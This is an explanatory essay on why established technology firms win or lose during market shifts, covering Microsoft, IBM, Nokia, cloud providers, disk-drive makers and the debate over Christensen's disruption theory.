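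In May 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its operating-system monopoly. They argued in *U.S. v. Microsoft* (US Department of Justice) that browsers could become a base for other software and so make it easier for rivals to compete with Windows. The judge found that Microsoft's own managers believed a good, free and heavily promoted browser would not win enough users unless they also restricted Netscape's access to customers (US Department of Justice, 2006).

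Microsoft required PC makers to include Internet Explorer with Windows and forbade them to remove it. Many large internet providers agreed that other browsers would make up no more than a quarter of the browser copies they distributed. By January 1998, the 15 major PC makers were shipping Netscape's browser with only 4 of their 60 product lines. A judge ruled in 2000 that Microsoft had broken the law and ordered its break-up. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but cancelled the break-up.

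Microsoft needed its engineers to catch up, but it also needed control over how new computers reached buyers. Bresnahan and colleagues conclude that its late start left it "with no legal way to win the browser war." Microsoft's experience therefore doesn't show that size alone is enough, because an incumbent without a monopoly could have spent as much on its browser and lost.

A rival explanation for Microsoft's later weakness on the web is that the case made it afraid of the courts. The suit is unlikely to explain the reorganisation, because Microsoft began moving the browser under the Windows division soon after August 1996, well before the suit. But Microsoft had settled an earlier antitrust case in 1994, so it already had reason to worry about the courts. The suit may have mattered more later, for example by discouraging Microsoft from using its browser to steer people away from Google.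 The histories do not show how much of Microsoft's restraint came from the law and how much from its wish to protect Windows.

Bresnahan finds that in the mid-1990s newcomers stopped displacing the leaders of the most important PC markets, just as the underlying chips began to improve faster. Rapid technical progress was apparently not enough to unseat a leader. The government blamed Microsoft for blocking its challengers, while critics such as the economist Richard Schmalensee thought the government had misunderstood how competition works in fast-changing industries.

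### Was the retreat a rational choice?

Dosi (2012), in *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"*, accepts the two histories but disputes their interpretation. In the original account, the costs of sharing assets shape managers' incentives, and pulling back looks like a reasonable response. Dosi thinks incentives are secondary to a company's skills, habits and shared picture of its own business, which change slowly even when top managers are replaced. IBM had every skill it needed to make PCs, but the PC group combined them in a way that clashed with how the rest of the company worked. Dosi likens explaining the outcome as a rational choice to the reasoning of Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that whatever happens is for the best.

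The criticism is partly fair. Bresnahan and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether IBM's top managers calculated that integration was best or the mainframe division won a political fight. They also note that mainframes were selling unusually well in the mid-1980s, and that the division would have looked far weaker if the same conflict had come in 1978. If the result depended on the business cycle, it is hard to see as the best choice for the company.

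But Dosi's alternative, an "IBM Holding" that would own both businesses without coordinating them, might not have worked either. Customers would still have associated both with IBM unless the PCs carried another name and people believed the two were really separate. The explanations imply different remedies, since a company can sell a business more easily than it can change its habits. Under each explanation, though, money and technical skill are not enough to keep an incumbent in a new market.

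### How IBM was overtaken indirectly

Bresnahan and Greenstein argued in 1999 that the threat to IBM's mainframes came much more from makers of minicomputers and workstations than from PC companies. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, describe how this happened. Customers and software writers had invested so much in IBM's mainframes that rivals could not challenge IBM directly. Firms such as DEC instead sold smaller machines that suited the different needs of engineers and scientists. These sales paid for better machines and attracted software, until the machines were good enough for IBM's own customers. IBM still led in mainframes in the 1990s, but that lead was worth much less.

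This route, which the authors call indirect entry, requires customers whom the leader serves badly and who will spend enough to pay for years of improvement. It can also mislead anyone who measures a shift's effects too early, or only in the old market, because the leader's share may not fall until the new machines are ready. In 2010 Bresnahan and Yin expected Microsoft to face the same kind of challenge from consumer technologies, though not soon.

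### Who won the web

New companies built the largest new businesses on the web. Amazon began selling books online in 1995, Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and none of them had an older business to protect. But Netscape lost the browser war and AOL bought it in 1999, and many other web start-ups failed.

Some established firms did adapt. AOL started as a closed online service but switched to the web early enough to become the largest American internet access provider, though it did not hold that position for long. IBM rebuilt itself around services for large organisations and adopted open systems even for its biggest customers. Microsoft won little of the new consumer business on the web, but demand for Windows and Office grew as people bought computers to get online. A shift can therefore make an incumbent larger even when it loses most of the new market.

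### The limits of two histories

IBM and Microsoft show that well-run, far-sighted companies can lose out in a technology shift, but not how often they do. Not all failures fit this pattern. DEC, whose machines had inspired many early PC designers, should have had an advantage in personal computers, but Technics History's *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026) calls its approach incoherent and out of touch and largely blames its chief executive, Ken Olsen. Explanations that centre on one person need some caution, though. Campbell-Kelly (2014), in *The Shaping of the Personal Computer*, complains that much journalism on the PC is bad history because it focuses on a handful of supposed visionaries, such as Steve Jobs and Bill Gates.

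The evidence is also weaker for IBM than for Microsoft. IBM's top committee left few written records, so the account of its decisions depends on second-hand reports and the later recollections of Bill Lowe, who had proposed the PC and took over the division again in 1985. The antitrust case made Microsoft's internal emails public, so its conflicts are easier to follow.

IBM's successful moves into electronic computing and later services, and Microsoft's into office software and games, are harder to explain. Bresnahan and colleagues suggest that these moves caused little conflict over shared assets, but they call that analysis preliminary and have no general theory of which assets a company must share. Without one, it is easy to find a diseconomy of scope after a company has failed and to overlook a similar conflict in one that succeeded. A proper test would need to identify the shared assets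 before anyone knew the result.

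## Which suppliers won and lost in smartphones and cloud computing

Microsoft beat Netscape partly because it controlled how new computers reached buyers. In 2007 Nokia had a comparable advantage in phones through its excellent supply chain and distribution network, and it sold about half the world's smartphones. By 2014 it had left the phone business. Cloud computing began at almost the same time, when Amazon started renting out computing power in 2006, but it did less damage to established firms. Microsoft failed in phones but became the second-largest cloud provider, so its general ability to adapt cannot explain both results.

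### How the smartphone market changed hands

The table gives each company's percentage of worldwide smartphone sales. The figures for 2007 to 2010 come from *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016), and those for 2016 come from the research firm Gartner (2017).

| Company | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 49 | 41 | 39 | 34 | had sold its phone business |
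| BlackBerry | 10 | 16 | 21 | 16 | under 1 |
| Apple | 3 | 7 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Samsung | too small to list | 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

The iPhone went on sale in June 2007, but three years later Nokia was still selling twice as many smartphones as any other company. BlackBerry phones gained market share until 2009. Their maker, Research In Motion (2011), reported record revenue of $19.9 billion for the year to February 2011, up 33%, but its share was already falling because the market was growing faster than the company. A year later, the company reported a 25% year-on-year fall in quarterly revenue. By the end of 2016, only about one new smartphone in 2,000 ran BlackBerry's operating system. In early 2011, the company's revenue alone would have suggested that the shift was helping the incumbent.

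Microsoft had sold phone software since 2000, and from 2011 it also supplied the software for Nokia's smartphones. But its system had only 2.8% of the market at the end of 2014 and 1.1% a year later (Gartner, 2016). In October 2017 a Microsoft executive announced that new features were no longer a priority, and *Operation Elop* (2018) describes this announcement as the end of the company's smartphone effort. That year, 85.9% of smartphones ran Android and 14.0% were iPhones, which left 0.1% for every other system (Gartner, 2018).

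Concentration fell among smartphone makers but rose among the operating systems their phones ran. In 2007 Nokia's 49% share alone contributed about 2,400 (49²) to the Herfindahl index for smartphone makers. By 2016 the index was below 1,000, because Samsung and Apple together had about a third of sales and many other firms shared the rest. The index for operating systems, however, was about 7,600 in 2017, which is close to a monopoly. Dozens of firms could make phones because nearly all of them used the same software.

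Apple and Google were large firms new to phones. Samsung already sold 13% of all mobile phones in 2007, so it counts as an incumbent that succeeded, although few of those phones were smartphones.

### Why Nokia could not match the iPhone

Nokia's managers understood the threat early, unlike Kasper's engineers, who had failed to see what was new about Canon's aligner. They knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had fairly good specifications for it. Chief executive Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo raised the lack of touchscreens at every executive meeting, according to a manager who worked close to him. Yet Nokia did not sell a touchscreen phone until October 2008, and its first high-end phone without a keyboard went on sale in October 2010.

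Phone makers had competed mainly on hardware and radio technology, and by those standards the first iPhone was poor. It could not use the faster 3G networks, which led some Nokia managers to dismiss it. Its advantage was its software, which Apple had adapted from its computers' operating system. The touchscreen could display whatever controls a program needed, whereas a phone with a keyboard had the same keys for every program. This made it worthwhile to write many more kinds of program for phones, and in July 2008 Apple opened an online store to sell them.

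Nokia's operating system, Symbian, used little memory and suited the weak processors of early smartphones. But Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues (2021), in *The curse of agility*, explain that Nokia had adapted it separately to many different phones. This produced dozens of versions, and a program that worked on one phone might not work on another. Suppose Nokia had 100 million phones in use, split evenly between 20 incompatible versions, and Apple had 30 million that all ran the same software. A developer could then reach 30 million people with one iPhone program but only 5 million with one Nokia program. Incompatibility therefore greatly weakened the network effect Nokia got from its larger market share.

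Some of Nokia's strengths became constraints. Mobile operators such as AT&T bought many of its phones, and a former executive recalled their chief executives telling Nokia not to make a phone with an app store, because they wanted to sell such services themselves. Nokia also earned most of its revenue from cheap phones. Around 2007 its top managers had to choose between two processor designs, and they preferred the one that kept costs down. Its expensive phones then had to match the features of rivals' phones with less computing power.

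Fear of cannibalisation also played a part. One top manager told Vuori and Huy that he could not publicly admit that Symbian needed replacing, because that would have hurt sales of Symbian phones. But Nokia did invest in replacements. Lamberg and colleagues list two new systems for expensive phones, Maemo and MeeGo, another for cheap ones, and prototypes that used Android. In 2010 Nokia stopped work on Maemo, which already ran on a phone it was selling, and started MeeGo with Intel. As with the leading aligner makers, the problem seems to have been less how much the company invested than how it used that investment.

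Vuori and Huy blame Nokia's failure in smartphones on fear inside the company. In 76 interviews, mostly with Nokia's managers and engineers, they heard that top managers were afraid of competitors and investors and demanded faster results. Middle managers were afraid of their bosses, some of whom shouted and banged tables, so they concealed delays and poor test results. Few top managers knew enough about software to notice. The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, when the outcome was already known. Vuori and Huy also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former Nokia managers. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main points.

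Lamberg and colleagues object that finding fear in a failed company does not show that fear caused the failure. From interviews with 28 former executives and industry experts, they conclude that Nokia abandoned Symbian too slowly and its possible replacements too quickly, and that constant reorganisation left nobody able to settle the matter. They concede that all research on Nokia is tentative until the company opens its archives. Another problem for the fear explanation is that Nokia rose to dominate the industry under Jorma Ollila, its chief executive from 1992 to 2006, whom managers described as the most frightening person there. Perhaps fear did more harm once success depended on software, because a team can fake a software demonstration more easily than a finished phone.

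### Why Nokia chose Windows over Android

In September 2010 Nokia replaced Kallasvuo with Stephen Elop, who had run Microsoft's business software unit. In February 2011 Elop announced that Nokia's smartphones would use Microsoft's Windows Phone. Nokia's managers had considered Android but did not want to become one of many firms selling phones with somebody else's software. Microsoft offered Nokia special terms and a leading position, while Google offered no special treatment, according to Aalto University's *Five things leaders should know about the power of emotions*. Vuori and Tushman (2024), in *Strategic decision-making at platform transitions*, conclude that executives in this position focus too much on how well their firm could compete within a platform and too little on whether the platform itself can compete.

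The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse* (Stratechery, 2025) that Nokia should have adopted Android early and relied on its supply chain and distribution. Samsung did roughly that. But HTC, which launched the first Android phone in 2008 and had 8% of the smartphone market by 2010, was no longer among the five largest makers in 2016. Android gave a phone maker modern software and a supply of apps, but every competitor got them too. Nokia was much larger than HTC and might have done as well as Samsung, though probably not as well as it had before 2007.

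Nokia survived by concentrating on equipment for mobile networks. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) dates this change to 2007–2013. Some former Nokia employees founded the start-up Jolla to continue work on the MeeGo operating system, but all operating systems outside the four best known together accounted for 0.1% of smartphone sales at the end of 2016.

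### How Google could give its software away

Google let phone makers use Android without paying for a licence, while Microsoft charged for its phone software until 2014. Google could afford this because it earned its money from advertisements beside search results. Suppose each smartphone owner's searches earn Google $10 a year. If Google charged $15 for a licence and the phone maker chose Microsoft's system instead, Google would earn no licence fee and might lose the $10 a year as well. Thompson writes that Google bought Android because it feared that Microsoft would dominate phones as it had dominated PCs.

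Google therefore entered the phone market partly to protect its old business, and the new product increased sales of the old one instead of cannibalising them. After seeing the iPhone, Google also dropped its original plans and copied Apple's touch interface. Market share is a poor guide to which supplier gained most. Apple did not license its software to other phone makers and sold far fewer phones, but Thompson estimates that it earned nearly all the industry's profit.

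Some large companies failed when they entered the smartphone market. Amazon launched its own phone in 2014 and wrote off $170 million within months because it sold poorly. Intel, whose processors ran most PCs, never won a lasting place in phones, which mostly use chip designs from the British company Arm. Apple had asked Intel to make the iPhone's processor, but Intel refused because it thought the price was too low. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, later said the company had badly underestimated how many phones Apple would sell.

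### Facebook, WhatsApp and Uber

Companies could offer services through smartphones without making phones or operating systems. Before its initial public offering in May 2012, Facebook, an incumbent from the desktop web, told investors that it earned no meaningful revenue from its phone apps. It then began placing advertisements among the posts people were already scrolling through. Facebook reported that phones brought in 23% of its advertising revenue in the last quarter of 2012 and 53% a year later. Its users kept the same accounts and friends when they moved to phones, so its network effect carried over.

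Part of that protection disappeared when phones gave people another ready-made network, their contact list. WhatsApp, a messaging service founded in 2009, used the phone numbers people had already saved, so new users did not have to find their friends again. It had about 450 million users and 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for about $19 billion in 2014. Facebook thus kept its lead partly by adapting its own product and partly by buying a firm that had built a new one.

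Uber, also founded in 2009, depended on drivers and passengers carrying phones that could report their location. Taxi companies had cars and licences but no comparable software. Uber recruited drivers who used their own cars.

### Cloud infrastructure

A company that buys its own servers has to buy enough for its busiest day. If it rents them from a cloud provider, it pays only for what it uses, and the provider can share the same machines among customers who are busy at different times. Amazon had large computer systems of its own but no business selling servers to other companies. It was also fairly small, with revenue of about $11 billion in 2006, while IBM and Hewlett-Packard (HP), which both sold servers, each had more than $90 billion.

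Amazon entered cloud computing at least two years before Microsoft and Google. Thompson dates both rivals' services to 2008, while Lauten and George (2023), in *The Race to Capture Value*, give 2010 for Microsoft and 2013 for Google. The dates differ largely because some mark a first announcement or limited service and others a full commercial launch. Lauten and George also note that the three companies' market shares follow their order of entry. This is weak evidence that entering first helped, since three firms would line up in that order by chance one time in six.

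Amazon has kept its lead in cloud infrastructure while losing share. It had over 32% of spending in 2021, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025). Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put its share at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, with Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. A year later the shares were 26%, 19% and 16%, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). But the market has grown so fast that Amazon's cloud sales still rose by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $46 billion.

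There are so few large providers partly because each needs enough sales to cover the cost of building data centres around the world. Customers also find it costly to leave once their data and programs are in place. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026) criticises providers for charging customers to move their data elsewhere. These obstacles to competition are real, although the article has reason to stress them because it calls for the three companies to sell off their cloud businesses.

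A market has room for more firms if it grows faster than the spending needed to compete in it. Between 2025 and 2026 the three leaders' combined share fell slightly, and demand for AI helped several newcomers. The quarterly cloud revenue of one of them, CoreWeave, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Investors will evidently fund a start-up's data centres if they expect enough demand.

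The need for capital explains why small firms struggled, but not why Amazon beat much larger ones. IBM was one of the four leaders in the mid-2010s, when the market was worth about $6 billion a quarter, as Mission Critical's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases* reported. By 2026 the market was worth $168 billion a quarter and IBM had about 1% of it. HP closed its public cloud service in January 2016. Oracle was growing strongly from a small base in 2017, according to Digitalisation World's *Cloud market keeps growing at over 40%*. By 2026 it had 4% of the market.

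IBM and HP had the most to lose from cloud computing, because a customer who rents computing power buys fewer servers. That fits the replacement effect, but Microsoft also sold software for companies' own servers and still built a cloud business with sales of $33 billion a quarter. It already had contracts with most large companies, and their programmers used its tools, so these customers could move to Azure, its cloud service, without starting again. IBM also had close ties with large customers, so such relationships were not enough by themselves.

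### Cloud software

The cloud also changed how companies sell software. Customers used to pay once for a program and install it, but can now subscribe and use it over the internet. Salesforce, founded in 1999, sold its software for managing sales and customers by online subscription from the start. Siebel, the market leader, first offered a similar product more than three years after Salesforce did, and Oracle bought Siebel in 2006.

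Switching to subscriptions is awkward for an established firm because its revenue falls before it rises. Suppose a program costs $1,200 to buy and customers replace it every four years. At $40 a month, a subscriber pays $1,920 over the same period but only $480 in the first year. A start-up avoids this problem because it has no one-off sales to lose. Adobe, which makes the image editor Photoshop, announced in 2013 that it would sell new versions of its main design programs only by subscription. Its revenue fell from $4.4 billion in 2012 to $4.1 billion in 2013, and its profit fell by about two-thirds. By 2016, revenue had reached $5.9 billion. Microsoft began selling Office by subscription in 2011, and by 2017 it was earning more from business subscriptions to Office than from traditional licences.

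Unlike Siebel, Adobe and Microsoft could change how they charged without rebuilding everything, because their main programs still ran largely on customers' own computers. Designers had also spent years learning Adobe's programs and had few good alternatives. But Adobe was slower than the start-up Figma to offer a good tool for designers to work together in a web browser. Adobe agreed to buy Figma for $20 billion in 2022 but abandoned the deal the following year after regulators objected.

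Lauten and George tried to measure the overall result using 262 listed companies that sell software to businesses. Total revenue rose from $99 billion in 2003 to $587 billion in 2023. Incumbents' revenue more than tripled to $323 billion, which left them with 55% of the total. Newcomers had about half of the revenue in applications and 40% in infrastructure.

Both authors work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that makes money when start-ups succeed. They count a company as an incumbent if it was on the stock market before late 2002, and this definition greatly affects their results. Incumbents therefore started with the whole market, so their share could only fall. The rule also makes Amazon an incumbent, although it had never sold business software, and Google a start-up, although it was already huge when it entered the cloud. Amazon's cloud sales were running at about $85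 billion a year in early 2023, and without them the incumbents' share drops from 55% to about 40%. The sample also leaves out start-ups that failed before listing their shares.

### Results by starting position

| Starting position | Gained or kept a strong position | Lost ground or stayed small |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Samsung (phones), Facebook (social networking), Microsoft (Azure and Office), Adobe (design software) | Nokia, BlackBerry, HTC and Microsoft (phones), IBM, HP and Oracle (cloud infrastructure), Siebel (sales software) |
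| Large firm from another market | Apple and Google (phones), Amazon and Google (cloud infrastructure) | Intel (phone processors), Amazon (phones) |
| Start-up | WhatsApp (until Facebook bought it), Uber, Salesforce, Figma, CoreWeave | Jolla (phone software) |

These are well-known companies rather than a representative sample, so the proportions mean little. The start-up row is especially misleading because it omits thousands of failed app makers and software firms. The table does show that incumbents had very different results within the same shift, and that large firms from other markets took the most valuable positions in both phones and cloud infrastructure.

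### Does winning one era handicap a firm in the next?

Thompson's general rule is to assume that the winners of one era will be at a disadvantage in the next because of their earlier success. In his account, Nokia and Microsoft thought their old strengths would carry over to smartphones and refused to build on a rival's system for fear of losing control. His exceptions are Google and Samsung, which adapted quickly, and Microsoft, which recovered after Satya Nadella became chief executive in 2014 and stopped putting Windows first.

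The rule does badly as a prediction that past winners will lose. Google had already won web search, Facebook social networking and Adobe design software. Thompson could reply that a handicapped firm sometimes wins anyway, but testing that claim requires comparing the old leader with its weaker rivals. Between 2007 and 2010, Nokia's share of all mobile phones fell from 38% to 29%, Motorola's from 14% to 2% and Sony Ericsson's from 9% to 3%. Motorola and Sony Ericsson had not led the old market, yet each lost a larger proportion of its share than Nokia did. Weak software seems to have handicapped phone makers more than past success did.

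A narrower version of the rule fits the phone market better. A firm that controls an old platform is reluctant to help a new one, even when its other products would benefit. Microsoft withheld Office from the iPad while it worked on a touchscreen version for Windows. Samsung had no important operating system to defend, and Google's search engine and Facebook's advertisements could make money on any phone. Even this version has exceptions, since Microsoft's server business and Adobe both put old sales at risk and came out larger.

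Thompson also had the benefit of hindsight on phones, since he stated his rule long after Nokia had failed. He applies it more cautiously to AI. He says he is more alert to the chance that Apple or Amazon will make wrong choices for years, but does not call either company doomed. AI is a fairer test of the rule, because nobody knew the outcome when he wrote. The evidence from Amazon is still inconclusive, since its cloud sales are growing while its market share shrinks.

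## Disk drives, where incumbents' delay has been measured

Fear of cannibalisation was only one of Nokia's problems, and nobody can say how much it contributed to the company's delay. Economists can measure its effect better in the industry that makes hard disk drives, the devices that store a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks. That industry went through the same kind of change several times in two decades, and a trade publication recorded nearly every company that took part.

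### Why researchers study disk drives

The disks shrank from 14 inches in diameter to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and finally 2.5 inches. For each new size, a manufacturer had to work out by trial and error how to arrange the parts, build new assembly lines and learn to make reliable drives in large numbers. Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, chose disk drives for studying business failure because companies in the industry rose and fell quickly, much as geneticists choose fruit flies because the flies have short lives.

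The trade publication *DISK/TREND Reports* appeared every year from 1977 to 1999 and covered prices, sales and manufacturers, including companies that announced a drive but never sold one. The data therefore include failed firms, which the early research on pioneers left out. Mitsuru Igami used the reports to build a dataset of 178 firms. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017) uses this dataset to measure what made incumbents slow, and an earlier draft (Igami 2013) sets out the method in detail.

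Across the four changes of size, only about half of the major incumbents ever sold the new drives. Those that did were roughly two years behind the entrants, and the others disappeared as demand for the old size dwindled. The draft also compares firms year by year, allowing for home region, type of business and the number of competitors. In any given year, an incumbent was about half as likely as an entrant to start making the new size. This probably understates the difference, because the comparison counts an entrant as waiting from the moment the industry agreed on the new size, even if the company did not exist yet.

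### Christensen's explanation

Christensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, blamed the incumbents' failures on good management. The first 8-inch drives stored less than 50 megabytes, while the mainframe makers who bought 14-inch drives wanted 300 to 400. A 14-inch manufacturer that asked its best customers about the smaller drive would have learned that they had no use for it. New companies instead sold 8-inch drives to minicomputer makers, who cared more about physical size. The drives' capacity then grew faster than mainframe users' needs, until 8-inch drives were good enough for mainframes too. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch drive, and none of the independent ones survived in the industry.

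Christensen used "disruption" in a narrower sense than the now common one of any upheaval in business. A disruptive innovation is at first worse than the existing product by the standards of the leading firms' main customers. It sells to people those firms serve badly or not at all, usually because it is cheaper, smaller or simpler. It then improves until the main customers will accept it, by which time the leading firms' products are better than those customers need. The leading firms could have made it but had sensible reasons not to.

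Christensen called an innovation "sustaining" if it made a product better for its existing customers, however difficult the technology was. Established disk-drive firms usually led in sustaining innovations. The theory therefore predicts that incumbents lose when the new product starts out unattractive to their best customers, not in technology shifts generally.

### Measuring the causes of delay

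Igami focused on the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so a manufacturer's new drives could take sales from its old ones. Igami sought to separate three influences on when incumbents adopted the new drives. Cannibalisation should slow them down, as Arrow argued, and preemption should speed them up, as Gilbert and Newbery argued. The cost of adopting the new technology could slow them down or speed them up.

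The first step was to estimate how buyers chose between drives. In the 2013 draft, the main equation is

ln(s / s₀) = constant − 3.28 × price + 0.91 (for a 3.5-inch drive) + 1.20 × ln(capacity) + popularity

where s is the market share of one type of drive, s₀ is the share of other storage devices, such as tape, and the price is in thousands of dollars. Raising a drive's price by $100 would cut its sales relative to those other devices by about 28%. On average, buyers would pay about $280 more for a 3.5-inch drive than for a 5.25-inch one with the same capacity (0.91 ÷ 3.28, in thousands of dollars). A simple comparison of prices and sales would give misleading results, because popular drives can also cost more. Igami therefore relied partly on prices in other regions, which reflect shared production costs but probably not local tastes.

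This kind of equation assumes that a new product takes buyers from the alternatives in proportion to their market shares. If old drives have 60% of the market and other devices have 40%, it implies that 60 of every 100 buyers of the new drive would otherwise have bought an old one. Tape was a poor replacement for a hard disk, so the true number was probably higher, which would mean the model understates cannibalisation.

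Next, Igami calculated how much profit each firm would make with any given number of competitors. Drives of the same size and capacity were nearly interchangeable, so Igami assumed that firms choose how many to ship and that the price settles where buyers will take them all. Suppose 100,000 new drives push down the price of old drives by $2. An incumbent that sells 500,000 old drives loses $1 million on them if it ships the new drives, while an entrant, which sells no old drives, loses nothing. But the incumbent loses the same $1 million if the entrant ships the new drives, so waiting protects its old profits only as long as others wait too.

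The last step brings in time. Each year, an incumbent can leave the industry, continue with old drives only, or pay a one-off cost to add new ones. A potential entrant can pay to enter or give up. All of them take their rivals' likely decisions into account. Apart from random differences between firms,

an incumbent adopts if (future profits with both drives − future profits with old drives only) > its adoption cost,

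an entrant enters if future profits with new drives > its entry cost.

Suppose an incumbent expects future profits of 5 if it sells only old drives and 7.5 if it sells both old and new ones, while an entrant expects 5.5 from selling new drives. Adopting the new drives is worth 2.5 to the incumbent and 5.5 to the entrant. If adopting costs the incumbent 3 and the entrant 5, the entrant adopts and the incumbent waits, even though the incumbent could adopt more cheaply.

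Nobody can observe these one-off costs directly, so Igami estimated them by finding the values that made the firms' actual decisions most likely, working backwards from 1998, when 5.25-inch drives had almost disappeared.

### Lower costs but less to gain

In the draft of Igami's study, adopting the new product cost an incumbent about $2.0 billion at the start of the period, while entry cost a newcomer about $4.6 billion. Both costs then fell by about 6% a year. Incumbents were slow to adopt even though it cost them less. The published study concludes that cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and entrants.

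That figure comes from a simulation of what would have happened if incumbents had ignored their old sales. Igami split each incumbent into two independent companies, one that kept selling 5.25-inch drives and one that decided whether to make 3.5-inch drives. The second company had no old profits to protect, and it adopted much earlier. In the draft's version of the simulation, about as many incumbents as entrants were making the new drives in the 1990s.

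Igami switched off preemption by having firms treat the number of future competitors as something they could not influence. In the draft, this widened the gap by 59%. Preemption therefore narrowed the gap, but not enough to cancel out cannibalisation. It also affected when incumbents adopted. Their estimated chance of adopting in a given year rose to 37% by 1988, just before demand took off, and then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and an additional maker could expect to earn little.

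Incumbents would have moved faster if they had been able to keep rivals out. Igami also simulated a patent rule, announced in advance, that allowed only the first group of adopters to make 3.5-inch drives. In that simulation, seven of the 11 incumbents adopted immediately in 1981, and no entrant ever joined them. That was partly because the entrants had not yet appeared in 1981, but the result fits the theory that incumbents invest early when that will keep rivals out.

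Some incumbents survived despite moving late. Four of the 11 incumbents were still making drives in 1998, compared with three of the 14 potential entrants. The samples are too small to prove much, but a single incumbent's chances seem to have been at least as good as a single entrant's, even though entrants as a group moved first. Rodime, the Scottish company that first made 3.5-inch drives in volume, announced in 1991 that it would file for bankruptcy and stop manufacturing.

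### What is left of the bureaucracy explanation

Igami argues that much of the incumbents' delay could have been a reasonable decision to protect existing profits. Before this study, the usual explanation was that large, old organisations become slow and set in their ways. If bureaucracy had been the main problem, the model should have shown a high adoption cost for incumbents.

Bureaucracy may still have held incumbents back. The estimated cost combines everything that made adoption harder or easier, so their experience and customer contacts may have more than made up for it. Five of the 14 potential entrants were Californian companies founded by former managers and engineers of existing drive makers. The incumbents had evidently employed people who were able and willing to make the new drives, but who left to do so. They could have left because the old firms were bureaucratic, or because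 the new drives were worth more to a company with no old drives to sell.

The cost comparison is also less certain than the headline result suggests. An entrant's $4.6 billion covers the full cost of entering the industry, and Igami assumes that it could recover $4 billion by leaving. He acknowledges that if only the remaining $0.6 billion counts as the cost of innovation, entrants may have been better at innovation itself. The estimates also depend on how much firms valued future profits. In the draft, Igami assumes that a dollar next year was worth 88 cents to them today. At 82 cents, the incumbents' cost is higher than the entrants' (1.7 against 1.4). He preferred 88 cents partly because lower values predicted too few adopters, although those values matched firms' individual decisions slightly better.

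A deeper problem is that the model assumes every firm correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would develop. In Christensen's account, incumbents went wrong because their customers gave them a misleading picture of demand. Because the model rules out forecasting errors, it cannot detect them and may attribute their effects to something else. Dosi's objection to treating IBM's retreat as a rational choice applies here too. Igami shows that well-informed, calculating firms could have behaved as the incumbents did, but not that the incumbents' managers made this calculation.

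The 14-inch and 8-inch drives went into different kinds of computer, so at first the 8-inch drives could hardly have taken sales from the 14-inch ones. Yet Igami reports that the other changes of size followed a similar pattern. Cannibalisation is therefore a less convincing explanation for those delays, unless managers were already looking several years ahead. Christensen's explanation fits them better, though each may be right about different generations of drives.

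### The case against disruption theory

The best-known attack on Christensen, the historian Jill Lepore's *The Disruption Machine* (2014), argued that he had chosen his cases selectively and that many of them did not fit his theory. One of his main examples was Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives. Its engineers had built 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985, but the company shelved them because its existing customers wanted more capacity. Conner Peripherals, a start-up whose founder had helped start Seagate, then built a large business selling 3.5-inch drives to the computer maker Compaq. But Seagate began selling 3.5-inch drives in 1988, and Lepore pointed out that it was the largest company in the industry in 1997, the year Christensen's book appeared. Slate (2014) noted that Seagate was still a leader 17 years later.

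Seagate was late to the new size but was not defeated. In 1996 it merged with Conner, the rival that had beaten it to that size, and so gained Conner's business. Many other drive makers also merged. Igami and Kosuke Uetake later reported that the number of drive makers fell from about a dozen to three between 1996 and 2016, while 3.5 inches remained the standard size for desktop computers. The industry had been famous for replacing its leaders, but it became highly concentrated once its main product stopped changing size.

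Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory more systematically in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had presented as examples of disruption, and consulted 79 experts on the industries concerned. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists how many cases matched each part of the theory:

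| Part of the theory | Cases that matched, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| Those products became better than customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond to the new product | 47 |
| The disruption displaced them | 48 |

Only seven cases, or 9%, matched all four parts. Four or five would have matched by chance even if the parts were unrelated, so seven is weak support for the idea that they belong together. The most common mismatch was over customers' needs. King wrote in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that products in airlines and surgery, for example, never became better than mainstream customers wanted. In other cases the incumbents had no good response. Postal services, for example, could hardly have stopped people from switching to email.

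The test used about one expert per case, so a single person's judgement could decide the result. It is also strict, since a case fails if any one part is missing. The figure of 48 displaced incumbents, or 62%, is weak evidence of how often incumbents lose in general, because Christensen and Raynor chose the cases to illustrate disruption. It is striking mainly because it is so low for cases chosen for that purpose.

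Christensen told *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2014 that his later books and articles had already dealt with Lepore's objections. Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, another defence of the theory, accused Lepore of trying to discredit it rather than correct its flaws. In a review of the research, Christensen and colleagues (2018) complained that the theory's core concepts were still "widely misunderstood". That is true of the popular use of the word "disruption", but it doesn't answer King and Baatartogtokh, who took their cases from Christensen's own work.

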